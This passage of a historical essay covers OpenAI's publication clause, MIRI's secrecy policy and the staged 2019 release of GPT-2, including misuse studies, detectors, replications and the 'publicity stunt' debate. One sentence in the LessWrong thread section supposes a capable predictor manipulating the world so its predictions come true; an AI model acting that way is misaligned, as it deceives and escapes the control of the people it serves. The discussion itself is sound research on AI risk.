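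Fear of misuse and fear of a race call for withholding different things. Someone worried about misuse will hold back a finished model that an amateur could run, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, while someone worried about a race will care more about the general methods that let a rival laboratory catch up. A company that withheld a model but published a paper explaining exactly how it works could reduce misuse while doing almost nothing about the race. The Charter's phrase "safety and security concerns" is broad enough to cover both. When OpenAI invoked the clause ten months later to withhold GPT-2, it named misuse as the danger.

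The critics probably influenced the clause, but they do not seem to have forced it on OpenAI. Alexander's essay reached Sutskever, who agreed with much of it and apparently needed little persuading. The Malicious Use report is closer to the Charter in date and vocabulary, but OpenAI staff wrote part of it, and Shevlane found that some people at OpenAI were already thinking about the problems of open publishing when it came out. These people belonged to much the same circle as the outsiders who shared their concerns.

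OpenAI took a less popular position than its competitors. Shevlane found that it was the only prominent AI laboratory making this argument publicly at the time. Machine learning researchers build careers on conference papers, and their colleagues expect them to post the accompanying software. Warning that this might have to stop was likely to annoy people OpenAI wanted to hire. But someone who worked at OpenAI and co-wrote the Malicious Use report told Shevlane that "talk is cheap" on publication norms, and that it was harder to do something about them.

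### How MIRI treated its own research

In November 2018, seven months after the Charter, MIRI adopted a far stricter policy than OpenAI's, under which researchers published their results unless they had a reason to keep them secret. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018), who led MIRI, announced that it would make most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would release those results only if it explicitly decided to, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety.

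MIRI was also withholding the kind of work that OpenAI had promised to share more of. Its researchers were trying to clarify basic ideas about how to direct a powerful AI towards a chosen goal, and they feared that the same ideas might help others build one. Soares illustrated the problem with interval arithmetic and probability theory. Interval arithmetic replaces a single number with a lower and an upper bound, which shows how large the error can be. It makes calculations more reliable but no faster, and Soares thought MIRI should spread its discoveries as widely as possible if they were like this. Probability theory cannot by itself recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to the discovery of the machine learning that can. MIRI could not tell in advance which example its own ideas would resemble, so Soares favoured "potentially very long" delays before sharing them.

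Soares had reasons besides danger. He thought MIRI's half-formed ideas would be of little use to others, and that explaining them took time away from research. Researchers had also said they thought more freely in closed meetings, where they could mention an idea to a colleague without first considering its consequences.

He expected the policy to make it harder for MIRI to recruit people, raise money and get useful criticism, and to reduce its chances to work with outsiders on the same problems. MIRI sold no products, so it had no revenue to protect by keeping secrets. That makes its secrecy better evidence of real fear than the same behaviour would be from a company looking for investors, as OpenAI was by then.

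Yudkowsky had already made secrecy a condition for building AGI responsibly. He wrote *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022) in 2017, but MIRI did not release it until five years later. The document listed "research closure", which means keeping results within the project, as a requirement. MIRI's public summary of its strategy in 2017 included the same requirement, alongside strong security against leaks and theft, trustworthy leadership, a commitment to the common good, enough resources and a heavy emphasis on making the AI safe. A project also needed a large enough lead to spend substantial time on safety, and a laboratory that publishes its methods gives away much of that lead.

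MIRI wrote in 2017 that it knew of no project that met all these conditions, a judgement that included OpenAI. The publication clause moved OpenAI a little closer to meeting one of them. Someone who accepted MIRI's standard could therefore welcome the clause and still think OpenAI unfit to build AGI.

### Doubts about secrecy among people who feared AGI

Some people in these circles disliked the turn to secrecy. In 2019 Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, argued on LessWrong that people had reasons other than evidence for predicting that AGI would arrive soon. In the debates about such forecasts, one participant complained that the community had worked openly for over a decade, with Bostrom and Yudkowsky publishing a great deal, but now hid its reasoning on the question that mattered most for its plans. This participant said that whoever settled the answer in private could abuse that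 position, and that those involved had thought much less about the downsides of secrecy than about its benefits. Another replied that it was unreasonable to expect open discussion of strategy for a technology that could do so much harm.

MIRI later moved some way towards the first view. When it released Yudkowsky's document in 2022, Rob Bensinger of MIRI explained under the post that the organisation was trying to share more of its thinking. He said it had become less confident about the best path and thought more candid conversation would improve the chances of survival. He was talking about MIRI's views on strategy, which it could publish without giving away technical results.

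The 2019 argument applies to OpenAI's stop-and-assist pledge, though it was not about OpenAI, because the pledge also depends on a forecast. When laboratories publish less, it is harder for OpenAI to estimate how close a rival is and for anyone else to check whether OpenAI is keeping its word. Yet in the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, racing teams are more careful when they know less. If real laboratories behave like this, publishing less could make the race safer but also make it harder to tell when the pledge requires OpenAI to stop competing.

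## How GPT-2 was withheld and then released in stages

On 14 February 2019, ten months after publishing its Charter, OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) but released only the smallest of the model's four versions. It cited the Charter's publication clause as a reason for withholding the other three, which it released over the next nine months.

### What GPT-2 could do

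OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. To avoid low-quality pages, OpenAI used only those that Reddit users had linked to and other users had rated well. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT. OpenAI described GPT-2 as a direct scale-up of GPT.

A model that predicts words can also write. It gives each possible next word a probability, picks one of the likelier words, adds it to the text and repeats. GPT-2 surprised people because it could stay on the subject for a page or more. In one of OpenAI's examples, a person supplied two sentences about scientists who find English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. GPT-2 continued the story, giving the unicorns four horns and introducing a Dr. Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz. As Shevlane observed, it had learned that a scientist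 working in the Andes might have such a name and employer.

OpenAI said that it usually took a few tries to get a good sample. About half the samples were reasonable on familiar topics such as Brexit, but GPT-2 did worse on technical subjects and sometimes described fires burning under water. It could also do some tasks without specific training. It scored 70.7 per cent on a test of working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, compared with a previous record of 63.7 per cent and human scores of at least 92 per cent. It was still far behind specialised programs at summarising and translating.

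### What OpenAI kept back

With the announcement, OpenAI published a technical paper, the text-generation code and the smallest model. It withheld the dataset, the training code and the larger models' weights. But the published code revealed the model's structure. One student who rebuilt GPT-2 told Shevlane that it was "basically 80% of what you need".

OpenAI feared that people would use large language models "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". It listed misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, spam, and phishing messages, which trick people into handing over passwords or money. People could already write all of these, but OpenAI worried that a machine would make them much cheaper to produce.

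OpenAI then quoted the Charter's sentence about publishing less, and said that GPT-2 might represent the "early beginnings" of the concerns behind it. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It believed AI researchers would eventually need publication norms (shared expectations about what to release, when and to whom) and hoped to start that discussion. It acknowledged that some researchers could rebuild GPT-2 and publish the result, but said that withholding the model would limit how many did so at first and give everyone else time to think.

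OpenAI had now publicly given specific reasons for withholding GPT-2, as the Malicious Use report recommended, and every harm it listed was a form of deliberate misuse. Withholding the weights did little to slow a race between laboratories, because a rival could still learn the method from the paper. By August the chip maker Nvidia had trained a similar model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI wrote that nobody could control this kind of research "without slowing down the progress of AI as a whole". Someone who feared a race might have welcomed the slowdown that OpenAI presented as a difficulty.

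### From withholding to staged release

In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, without saying that it would ever release the larger versions. In May it released the second-smallest version and officially described its approach as "staged release", explaining that larger versions would follow gradually so that people could study the effects of each. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) treated this as a change of stance.

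*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's main report on the episode, says that OpenAI adopted staged release "instead of releasing the full 1.5 billion model in February". OpenAI's staff may have intended this from the start, but they did not announce it at the time.

| Date in 2019 | Size first given | Corrected size | What OpenAI released with it |
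|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 117 million | 124 million | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 345 million | 355 million | Samples of text from all four versions and part of the training dataset |
| 20 August | 762 million | 774 million | First version of the report and a model-sharing agreement for others to copy |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 1.558 billion | Updated report and a program for detecting GPT-2's text |

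Sources give different sizes for the same models because, as OpenAI later explained, its original counts "were wrong due to an error".

In May OpenAI justified the second release partly by saying that many others could already train an equally good model. It also considered how easily people could get coherent text out of each version, the demand for harmless uses, and whether anyone had misused the version already out. By August people were using GPT-2 to complete computer code and correct grammar, and OpenAI had found no attempts at malicious use.

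### What the partner researchers found

OpenAI knew little about the dangers when it began. A senior employee told Shevlane that he was alarmed in April when a colleague on the policy team pointed out that they were "nowhere near where we need to be" in the research needed to make good decisions about release.

OpenAI gave four academic groups access to the larger models. A group at Cornell University studied whether readers believed GPT-2's writing, and a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use it. Researchers at the University of Oregon examined its biases. A group at the University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could still recognise GPT-2's text after the model had been fine-tuned (trained further on a narrower set of documents).

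Under the standard agreement that Solaiman and colleagues published, a partner had to report to OpenAI every four weeks and show the company any paper 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication of this research into the dangers of its own model, but only on safety grounds.

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of the technology group Politiwatch tested whether readers found GPT-2's articles credible. In their early tests, a person picked the better articles before readers saw them. OpenAI reported in August that 72 per cent of one group of readers found such articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real New York Times articles.

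Kreps and McCain then tested the models without a human editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three largest models, all starting from the first sentence of a New York Times report on the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray advertisements. For each model, 200 people recruited online read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the three ratings into a credibility score from 1 to 10.

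The average score was 6.07 for the 355-million model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the two largest was not statistically significant, although 19 readers gave the full model top marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the 774-million model. Some readers noticed mistakes but still found the story credible because it sounded plausible. In written comments, several readers suspected fake news, but nobody suggested that a machine had written the story.

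OpenAI took the small gap between the two largest models as a reason to release the full one. This makes sense once the 774-million-parameter model is public, because only the added danger matters. But a developer who compares each version only with the previous one could release a very persuasive model in a series of small steps. The larger increase in the Cornell scores, 0.65 points, came with the 774-million-parameter model, which OpenAI had released in August, two months before Kreps and McCain wrote up these results. OpenAI said in its August post that the early findings on credibility made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models".

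The Middlebury researchers, Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie, fine-tuned four copies of GPT-2 on extremist writing. They trained one on the manifestos of white supremacist attackers, one on speeches by the leader of Islamic State, one on Marxist-Leninist texts and one on anarchist texts. They gave each copy the opening "The greatest danger facing the world today is", then fed the last sentence of its answer back to it three times to get a longer passage.

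Newhouse and his colleagues concluded from about 50 passages per copy of GPT-2 that each copy had quickly picked up the vocabulary of its ideology and mostly kept to its views. The white supremacist copy did produce several lines calling for the destruction of Christianity, apparently because one manifesto had set out its opponents' arguments to refute them. An extremist group could therefore have used GPT-2 to produce propaganda in bulk, but they had not yet tested whether the passages would convince anyone.

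OpenAI also ran its own tests for bias. GPT-2's text tended to portray criminals as men, for example, but the two largest versions did not differ significantly in their biases about gender, race or religion. OpenAI had named biased language as a reason for withholding the model, and these results were no reason to treat the largest version differently from the one before it.

### Detection and actual misuse

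Releasing GPT-2 would be less risky if software could reliably recognise its writing. Solaiman and colleagues first tried a simple detector based on how often words and pairs of words appeared. On text that was half human and half machine-written, where guessing would be 50 per cent accurate, it was 88 per cent accurate for the smallest model but only 74 per cent for the largest. For the November release they trained a better detector, built on another language model, RoBERTa, which was about 95 per cent accurate on text from the full GPT-2.

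In August OpenAI had estimated that a detector in everyday use would probably need to be 99.9 to 99.99 per cent accurate, because machine text may be rare. If GPT-2 wrote 10,000 of a million posts on a website, a detector that correctly classified 95 per cent of both machine and human posts would catch 9,500 of GPT-2's posts but also flag 49,500 by people. Only 16 per cent of the flagged posts would be GPT-2's, compared with 91 per cent if the detector were 99.9 per cent accurate.

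The Middlebury group suggested the more modest goal of using imperfect detectors to identify suspicious accounts. The detector they tried missed most of the text from their fine-tuned models but almost never flagged human writing as machine-generated. If it flagged even one or two per cent of an account's posts, investigators would have good reason to be suspicious.

To look for misuse, OpenAI's staff monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate campaigns. They found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2 but no sign that anyone had written code to do it. OpenAI thought that press coverage of its announcement had prompted the discussion, which had declined by mid-May. In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but admitted that it could not see everything, because governments and skilled criminals are hard to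 observe. Solaiman and colleagues knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

The delay may have prevented some misuse, but the smaller versions were public for months and OpenAI found no misuse of those either. More likely, GPT-2 was less useful to spammers than OpenAI had feared. Solaiman and colleagues noted that producing convincing messages consistently was still difficult without a person checking them. They expected staged release to hinder mainly people with little or moderate skill, rather than governments, which could train their own models. Those less skilled people turned out to be a less immediate threat than OpenAI had thought.

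Jack Clark, who ran OpenAI's policy team in 2019, reconsidered the episode five years later. *3rd June 2024* (Willison, 2024) quotes his warning that the severity of a technology's effects is hard to foresee, which is a serious problem for anyone who uses imagined risks to justify present policy. Clark still supported one recommendation from the GPT-2 announcement, that governments should monitor AI more systematically.

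### How long the delay lasted

OpenAI could delay access to a model like GPT-2 only until someone else released one. Shevlane estimated that about four to seven months passed before a malicious person could have downloaded a model similar to the full version, and judged the staged release a partial success.

The lower figure presumably reflects Grover, a model built by researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) describes how Grover writes a whole article from a headline such as "Link Found Between Vaccines and Autism". Readers found its propaganda more trustworthy than human-written disinformation. Rowan Zellers, the lead author, told Shevlane that the group had first sought access to GPT-2. OpenAI offered only a demonstration of a middle-sized version, without the weights or any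 way to change how it chose words, so the group built its own model in less than two months.

When Zellers and colleagues presented Grover in late May, they kept the largest version off the internet but published the training code, which OpenAI had withheld for GPT-2. Zellers also sent the weights of the largest version to researchers who emailed him, after looking up their names online. Shevlane called this process very insecure.

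Zellers thought that keeping such models from researchers was more dangerous than releasing them, because nobody could prepare a defence against a model they could not study. He cited Grover, which recognised its own articles with 92 per cent accuracy, while the best other detectors managed 73 per cent. OpenAI's later work partly undermines this argument. A detector built from RoBERTa, a model not designed to write text, identified GPT-2's writing better than a detector of the same size built from GPT-2. Training it required samples of GPT-2's writing but not its weights, and OpenAI had published a large collection of samples in May. But detectors trained on text produced with one method of choosing words sometimes did no better than guessing on text produced with another. Researchers who had the weights could have generated samples with as many methods as they liked.

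On 20 August OpenAI wrote that nobody had yet publicly released a model as large as the full GPT-2. Two days later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, graduate students at Brown University, and their colleagues publicly released the weights of a model the same size as the full GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, in *OpenGPT-2*. By their own measurements, their model was generally slightly worse than the full GPT-2 and better than the version OpenAI had just released. They argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on such models being difficult to copy.

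Gokaslan and Cohen made their copy with about $500,000 worth of computing, which Google provided free. Gokaslan told Shevlane that most of it was wasted and that a patient person could have trained the model for less than $10,000. He thought Google helped because it wanted to show how well its chips, which it rents to customers, could train large models. But Google's team asked the students to release the result quietly. The students also rebuilt the dataset that OpenAI had withheld, and Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reported that people were still downloading it nearly 500,000 times a month.

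In September the software company Salesforce released CTRL, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters that gave users more control over its output, such as by letting them request text in the style of Reddit's conspiracy theory page. Salesforce argued that publication would help others check its results and develop defences, and that researchers could not prevent misuse by regulating themselves. It consulted the Partnership on AI, a non-profit where companies and other groups discuss good practice, but did not contact OpenAI's policy team.

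Shevlane called Salesforce's CTRL the "final nail in the coffin" of the attempt to delay access. Solaiman and colleagues, however, cited the decision to publish it as an example of a company trying out the Partnership's work on responsible publication. Both descriptions are fair, because Salesforce considered the risks, as OpenAI had urged laboratories to do, but reached the opposite conclusion and published the model.

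Several other developers also held back large models. Hugging Face, a company that publishes language software, said in May that it would not release a larger model until OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 Labs kept to the sizes already available, although it thought people were exaggerating the danger of fake news. Nvidia published the code for its 8.3-billion-parameter model but not the weights, and researchers at Facebook and Harvard withheld a model that was nearly as large as GPT-2. A student in Munich who had announced that he would publish his own copy of GPT-2 changed his mind after talking to other researchers.

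OpenAI concluded in August that coordination was "difficult, but possible". Few of the companies seem to have held back because they shared its fears. AI21 said it was following OpenAI's lead out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the problem. A Hugging Face employee told Shevlane that it would have been unfair to get ahead of OpenAI after borrowing so much from its work, and an OpenAI employee said that Nvidia wanted to avoid bad publicity. Companies can therefore follow a shared expectation without believing in the danger behind it. But they gave up little by waiting, since they could keep using their models privately. It would be much harder to persuade a company to stop developing a model, as OpenAI had promised to do if a rival came close to AGI.

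By November, withholding the full GPT-2 no longer did much to limit access to models like it. The senior employee admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision to release it. OpenAI said that although others had released larger models since August, it had kept to its schedule to give researchers an example of a complete staged release. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, had told MIT Technology Review in August that staging was not particularly useful for a model so easy to copy, but might set a precedent for later ones.

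Copying a model like GPT-2 has since become so cheap that a similar delay would be much harder to achieve. In *28th May 2024*, Willison (2024) described a program by Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, that could train a model equivalent to the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for $20.

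## The charge that withholding GPT-2 was a publicity stunt

Many machine-learning researchers thought that OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 in February 2019 to attract attention. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a mid-2019 LessWrong post, describes this as the main reaction in the news and on Twitter, but cautions that Twitter favours anger. If these researchers were right, OpenAI's warning was a form of advertising and not a concession to anyone.

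### Why researchers suspected a stunt

Ryan Lowe, a doctoral student at McGill University who had been an intern at OpenAI in 2017, gave the fullest account of the supposed motive in *OpenAI's GPT-2*, though he was inclined to doubt it. The theory was that OpenAI knew journalists would write more about its research if they could call it dangerous, so it withheld the model, and the alarming stories that followed made both OpenAI and its safety work look more important. Lowe added that publicity helps a non-profit by bringing in donations. OpenAI was about to have another reason to want publicity, because within weeks Altman was circulating a draft announcement of a profit-making arm, which would need investors.

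Specialists were suspicious partly because GPT-2 looked ordinary to them. The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the machine-learning group fast.ai, wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) that most academics who study language processing were hostile. They said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI could have no reason for secrecy except hype.

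One researcher quoted by Shevlane joked on Twitter that GPT-2 had beaten the previous record on a set of Wikipedia articles by 0.8 points, "So it's dangerous now." The points measure perplexity, or how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. GPT-2 reduced the record from 18.3 to 17.48, which means it gave the correct next word a probability of about 5.7 per cent on (geometric) average, compared with 5.5 per cent for the earlier model. Another researcher wrote that OpenAI seemed to think it was somehow special, although its work was "straight down the middle of the mainstream".

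Other people could also repeat the work. An assistant professor at New York University told the press that one person with enough computing power could do it in a month or two. Howard estimated that it would cost about $50,000, though trial and error might double that. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters as GPT, which OpenAI had trained in a month on eight graphics processors, so he assumed that eighty processors could train GPT-2 in the same time. Renting ten servers with eight processors each would cost about $5,300 per server. Someone willing to wait ten months could instead buy the equipment for about $20,000. A government that wanted to influence a foreign election could easily afford either option, and Howard thought such well-funded groups were the most serious threat.

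The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American group that campaigns for civil liberties online, objected that OpenAI had given a few journalists access to the full model before publishing the research. The press then ran headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse", and independent researchers could not use the model to check whether such headlines were justified. The EFF also complained that OpenAI had published only a list of general risks, with nothing resembling a rigorous assessment. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell called a headline about an AI "too dangerous to release" overwrought, although she found GPT-2's writing astoundingly humanlike.

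Shevlane pointed out that a powerful new ability often earns a laboratory scientific credit and also makes its work risky, so OpenAI could hardly warn of the risk, however carefully, without seeming to claim the credit. University researchers already resented company laboratories for promoting their papers more effectively and getting a disproportionate share of citations. Many of them saw OpenAI's explanation for withholding GPT-2 as another attempt to call an incremental advance a breakthrough.

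None of these objections rests on a fear of catastrophic AI, and some of the hostility came from people who rejected that fear. Lowe wrote that many researchers saw OpenAI as self-righteous, as frightening people with a misguided idea of an "AI singularity", or as a vehicle for Musk's ego, though Musk had left the board a year earlier.

### Objections that did not require bad faith

The EFF criticised how OpenAI had decided to withhold GPT-2, but did not say whether OpenAI should have released it. It asked OpenAI to give academics the full model and to consult outside experts before making a similar decision. It also rejected OpenAI's description of the decision as an "experiment in responsible disclosure". Responsible disclosure is the computer-security practice that the Malicious Use report took as its model. The EFF argued that nobody could fix the public's vulnerability to convincing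 fake text the way a programmer fixes a software flaw, and that OpenAI had set no date for a full release.

The EFF also worried about a race, but it blamed secrecy, whereas Bostrom had blamed openness. It feared that if other companies copied OpenAI, a collaborative field would turn into something like an arms race between corporate giants. Both could be right, since secrecy can make companies more competitive while leaving fewer of them able to compete. The EFF was mainly concerned about who could take part in research, and Bostrom about how much time the leader would have for safety work.

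Hugh Zhang, a language researcher at Stanford, argued for openness in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, an essay in the online AI magazine The Gradient. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. Knowing about a bomb doesn't protect anybody from it, so governments have to restrict access. But a deceptive technology loses most of its power once people know what it can do. Stalin could have his enemies removed from photographs because few people realised that anyone could alter a photograph, whereas nearly everyone now knows about Photoshop. Zhang wanted people to learn about machine-written text in the same way, and thought OpenAI should at least commit to a release date.

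By Zhang's reasoning, the publicity that annoyed other critics was useful, because it warned millions of people that a machine could write a plausible news story. His comparison is weaker for text that misleads people by its quantity, because a reader who knows that programs can write comments still can't tell whether a thousand comments on a website came from a thousand people.

Zhang also doubted that GPT-2 was good enough to misuse. He noted that OpenAI had selected both the prompt and the best story, and that a story about talking unicorns makes other nonsense harder to notice. One of GPT-2's creators then pointed out that Zhang had looked at the wrong set of unselected samples, and Zhang added a correction saying that the right set was much closer in quality to the selected stories. He thanked OpenAI for raising the question of misuse and did not accuse it of inventing the danger.

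### What OpenAI's defenders said

Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied to Zhang in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*. He agreed that the method was not very new but denied that the improvement was small. GPT-2 had cut the best perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a word from a long passage, from 99 to 8.6. People score about 1 or 2. The average probability of the correct word thus rose from about 1 per cent to nearly 12 per cent. Even the small gain mocked in the Twitter joke was more impressive than it looked, because the previous record-holder had trained on that collection of Wikipedia articles and GPT-2 had not, although 2 to 9 per cent of the collection overlapped with its training data.

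Lowe was more impressed by the writing itself. In 2016 he had searched the output of his own dialogue program for a single plausible sentence. He doubted that a colleague would have believed him if he had said, a day before the announcement, that a machine wrote the unicorn story. He thought OpenAI had been fairly honest about its examples, since it published hundreds of unselected samples and stated how many attempts each selected one had taken, but he still wanted to know how many prompts it had tried.

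Howard thought the academics were judging GPT-2 by the wrong standard. Researchers reward a new technique, but the public cares about what a technology can do, and every non-specialist he spoke to was amazed. He added that the hardest step in technology is usually showing that something is possible. He had been warning about the misuse of language models for some time, but few people outside the field took notice until they saw the stories GPT-2 wrote.

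That defends the announcement more than the withholding, about which Howard was undecided. He valued the couple of months that OpenAI had probably given people to prepare, and did not want AI researchers to think it acceptable to release a dangerous tool without warning. But he thought the only practical defence against machine-written propaganda was to use similar tools to detect and answer it, and that people without much money would not have them. He expected that releasing GPT-2 would bring malicious use sooner and that withholding it would weaken the defence, and both outcomes seemed bad to him.

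Zelikman was more certain. He worried most about astroturfing, in which a company or government fakes popular support. In an earlier American dispute over internet regulation, somebody had submitted many fake public comments, which were recognizable as fake because their wording was nearly identical. GPT-2 could have produced a different short comment each time. He also called the case a "toy example", meaning that researchers could practise making such decisions while the consequences were limited.

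Zelikman even defended the publicity, in a passage headed "Legislation Needs Hype". He wanted new laws on how companies use AI, and thought a plain refusal to release GPT-2 would move people more than a promise to release it once better laws existed, which might sound like a threat. He saw the attention as part of what made the decision worthwhile. So to prove their charge, the critics would have to show both that OpenAI wanted publicity and that it did not believe its warning.

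Lowe admitted that outsiders could not rule out that OpenAI mainly wanted money and influence. He trusted OpenAI because he knew many of the people involved, which is some evidence but would not convince a stranger. He also argued that the issue deserved attention even if OpenAI had raised it out of greed. That is true, and it gave researchers a good reason to stop joking and discuss publication norms. But the argument helps less in deciding whether OpenAI had made a concession, because that depends on why OpenAI acted.

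### First reactions from people worried about AI risk

In 2015 Alexander had hoped that OpenAI had some process for deciding what not to share too quickly. But when he wrote about GPT-2 in Slate Star Codex's *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?* (2019), four days after the announcement, he did not mention that OpenAI had withheld it. He focused on how it worked. GPT-2 had continued a battle scene with the right characters and the conventions of fantasy, but it was inconsistent about whether there were one or two magic rings. Alexander compared this to dreaming, in which the brain also keeps predicting what comes next without checking against the world.

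A machine-learning researcher wrote to Alexander that GPT-2 was only a "brute-force statistical pattern matcher" that blended up the internet. Alexander replied that people also blend what they have experienced, only more finely (SSC Podcast, 2019).

The two men disagreed about how much it mattered that GPT-2 was mostly a larger version of an existing model, as did OpenAI's critics and defenders. A specialist reviewing it as research could reasonably call it incremental, but someone wondering how AGI might arrive could find it more important than a clever new method, because it suggested that developers might get much further just by making their models larger.

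Rohin Shah took roughly this view in the Alignment Newsletter. He was surprised that a model ten times as large, trained on about ten times as much data, could produce such results. He thought they gave a lot of support to the idea that enough computing power and varied data could produce generally capable AI. He wrote little about the release, noting only that it was unusual for research, that it accorded with the Charter, and that people had argued about it on Twitter for days, a debate he had not followed closely enough to summarise.

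If Shah was right about what GPT-2 showed, the published paper gave rival laboratories a reason to build larger models and a method for doing so. Neither he nor Alexander raised this as an objection in these pieces.

Others on LessWrong discussed what a stronger successor to GPT-2 might do. *Implications of GPT-2*, a thread started by the user Gurkenglas, opens with the idea that such a model might imitate people well enough to simulate a group of AI safety researchers, who could then work on the problem of controlling AI. Another user replied that a sufficiently capable predictor might instead learn to manipulate the world so that its predictions came true. The same user doubted that GPT-2 could sort a list of four numbers. The thread was about the dangers of a much more powerful machine, and fake news did not come up.

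The community played with the smallest GPT-2. People at LessWrong trained it on the site's posts and comments, let it post in the comment section on 1 April, and then banned it. Yudkowsky does not appear to have published an assessment of OpenAI's decision in February or March, though he may have commented in passing. According to *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, someone trained a copy of GPT-2 on his collected writings and posted the best imitations online.

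The clearest statement from MIRI came after those first two months, from Buck Shlegeris, one of its researchers. He told Shevlane that he began a June 2019 discussion of the matter with a student by saying that releasing GPT-2 would not do much direct harm. He thought a program that made it easier to generate "babbling text" was a small danger compared with the far more powerful systems to come. He supported OpenAI because it was encouraging laboratories to be cautious before those systems existed.

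Shlegeris therefore valued the precedent while largely agreeing with the sceptics about the model. The people who thought GPT-2 itself could do serious damage were mostly not AI-risk writers, and included Howard, Zelikman and some OpenAI staff. Alexander and Shah belonged to neither group, at least in what they wrote that February. Their lack of complaint is weak evidence that they approved of the withholding, and weaker evidence that they thought it addressed their concerns about a race.

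### What OpenAI's staff said about their motives

Shevlane's anonymous interviews give the best view of the decision from inside OpenAI. A senior employee he called Cameron said that staff spent much of 2018 trying out GPT-2 and asking other people whether "deep fakes for text" were something to worry about. Most of those they asked were unsure, and so was he. Some told him not to release it before the American elections that November. Around December or January, he sat in an airport generating false stories about Brexit and the singer Miley Cyrus shoplifting. He posted samples to his colleagues with a note of how many attempts each had taken, and they became much more alarmed.

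This suggests that the fear of misuse was real and existed before OpenAI had an audience for it. But Cameron also called withholding the model "a symbolic thing", and Robin, another staff member, agreed that it was partly symbolic. They wanted to see what would happen if a laboratory departed from the usual practice of releasing everything. Cameron expected AI to advance quickly, and argued that if OpenAI did not start changing publication norms while doing so still seemed "like a big joke", the field would not be ready when it mattered, perhaps five years later.

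In January 2019, Google researchers published a post about Transformer-XL, a related language model, and listed generating long, realistic articles among its exciting possible uses. This gave Cameron and his colleagues a reason to hurry. They concluded that other laboratories were about to start talking about such systems and would release them in the normal way. Cameron recalled thinking, "We should try and frame this."

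A critic could read that sentence as an admission that the decision was a publicity stunt, since publicists try to frame a subject before their competitors do. But OpenAI also had a practical reason to go first, because withholding GPT-2 would have set no example once Google had released a similar model. Its hurry to act before Google did may also help explain why it published so little analysis of the risks, and was an odd way to persuade other laboratories to take their time.

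Cameron gave these interviews after the event, at least partly in 2020, when he had a decision to defend and time to find a good reason for it. But he volunteered motives that someone concerned only with OpenAI's reputation might have left out.

### How a symbolic motive differs from an insincere one

A fire drill is symbolic, in that nobody expects a fire that day, but its organiser is sincere as long as he does not claim that the building is burning. OpenAI's decision would have been a sham if its staff had thought that language models posed no danger and had pretended otherwise to get attention. It would have been partly misleading if they had feared later models but knowingly exaggerated the threat from GPT-2.

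OpenAI was open about wanting to set an example. Its announcement presented the decision as an experiment meant to start a discussion about publication norms, and that discussion did take place. *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms in the AI Research Community*, published by CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, describes it as the most attention-grabbing debate about AI governance of 2019. The headlines were far more confident than OpenAI's statement, but OpenAI shares some of the blame because it approached journalists first.

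The amount of publicity is not evidence of which motive was stronger, because a laboratory needs attention whether it wants to change other people's behaviour or become famous. In the same year, Facebook quietly withheld Pluribus, a poker program that people could have used to cheat online. That may have protected online players, but it did little to influence other laboratories. Cameron told Shevlane that OpenAI had made a "loud enough noise" about the dangers to change how the press treated new AI systems, so other companies now had to consider bad publicity before releasing one. OpenAI may have approached journalists for this reason, but Cameron was describing the effect and did not say that OpenAI had planned it.

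The backlash against OpenAI is a little more informative. Cameron said he and his colleagues had expected a bad reaction, and they got one from the researchers OpenAI needed to recruit. But a company might accept the contempt of specialists in return for worldwide fame, so the backlash does not settle the matter either.

OpenAI's later conduct is better evidence of its motives. By the end of February it had received most of the publicity it was going to get, yet it spent months working with outside researchers and looking for misuse. In August, its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* said that OpenAI planned to release the full model within a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the version already out could change this. A company interested only in attention would have had little reason to do this work, although one accused of a stunt might have done some of it to save face.

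Clark later admitted that his forecast was mistaken, which also suggests that his fear was sincere. In *GPT-2 five years later*, Willison (2024) quotes him comparing such predictions to trading on the stock market, where a person can be right about what will happen but wrong about when. By then Clark worked for Anthropic, so he had less reason to protect OpenAI's reputation, though he still had his own to protect.

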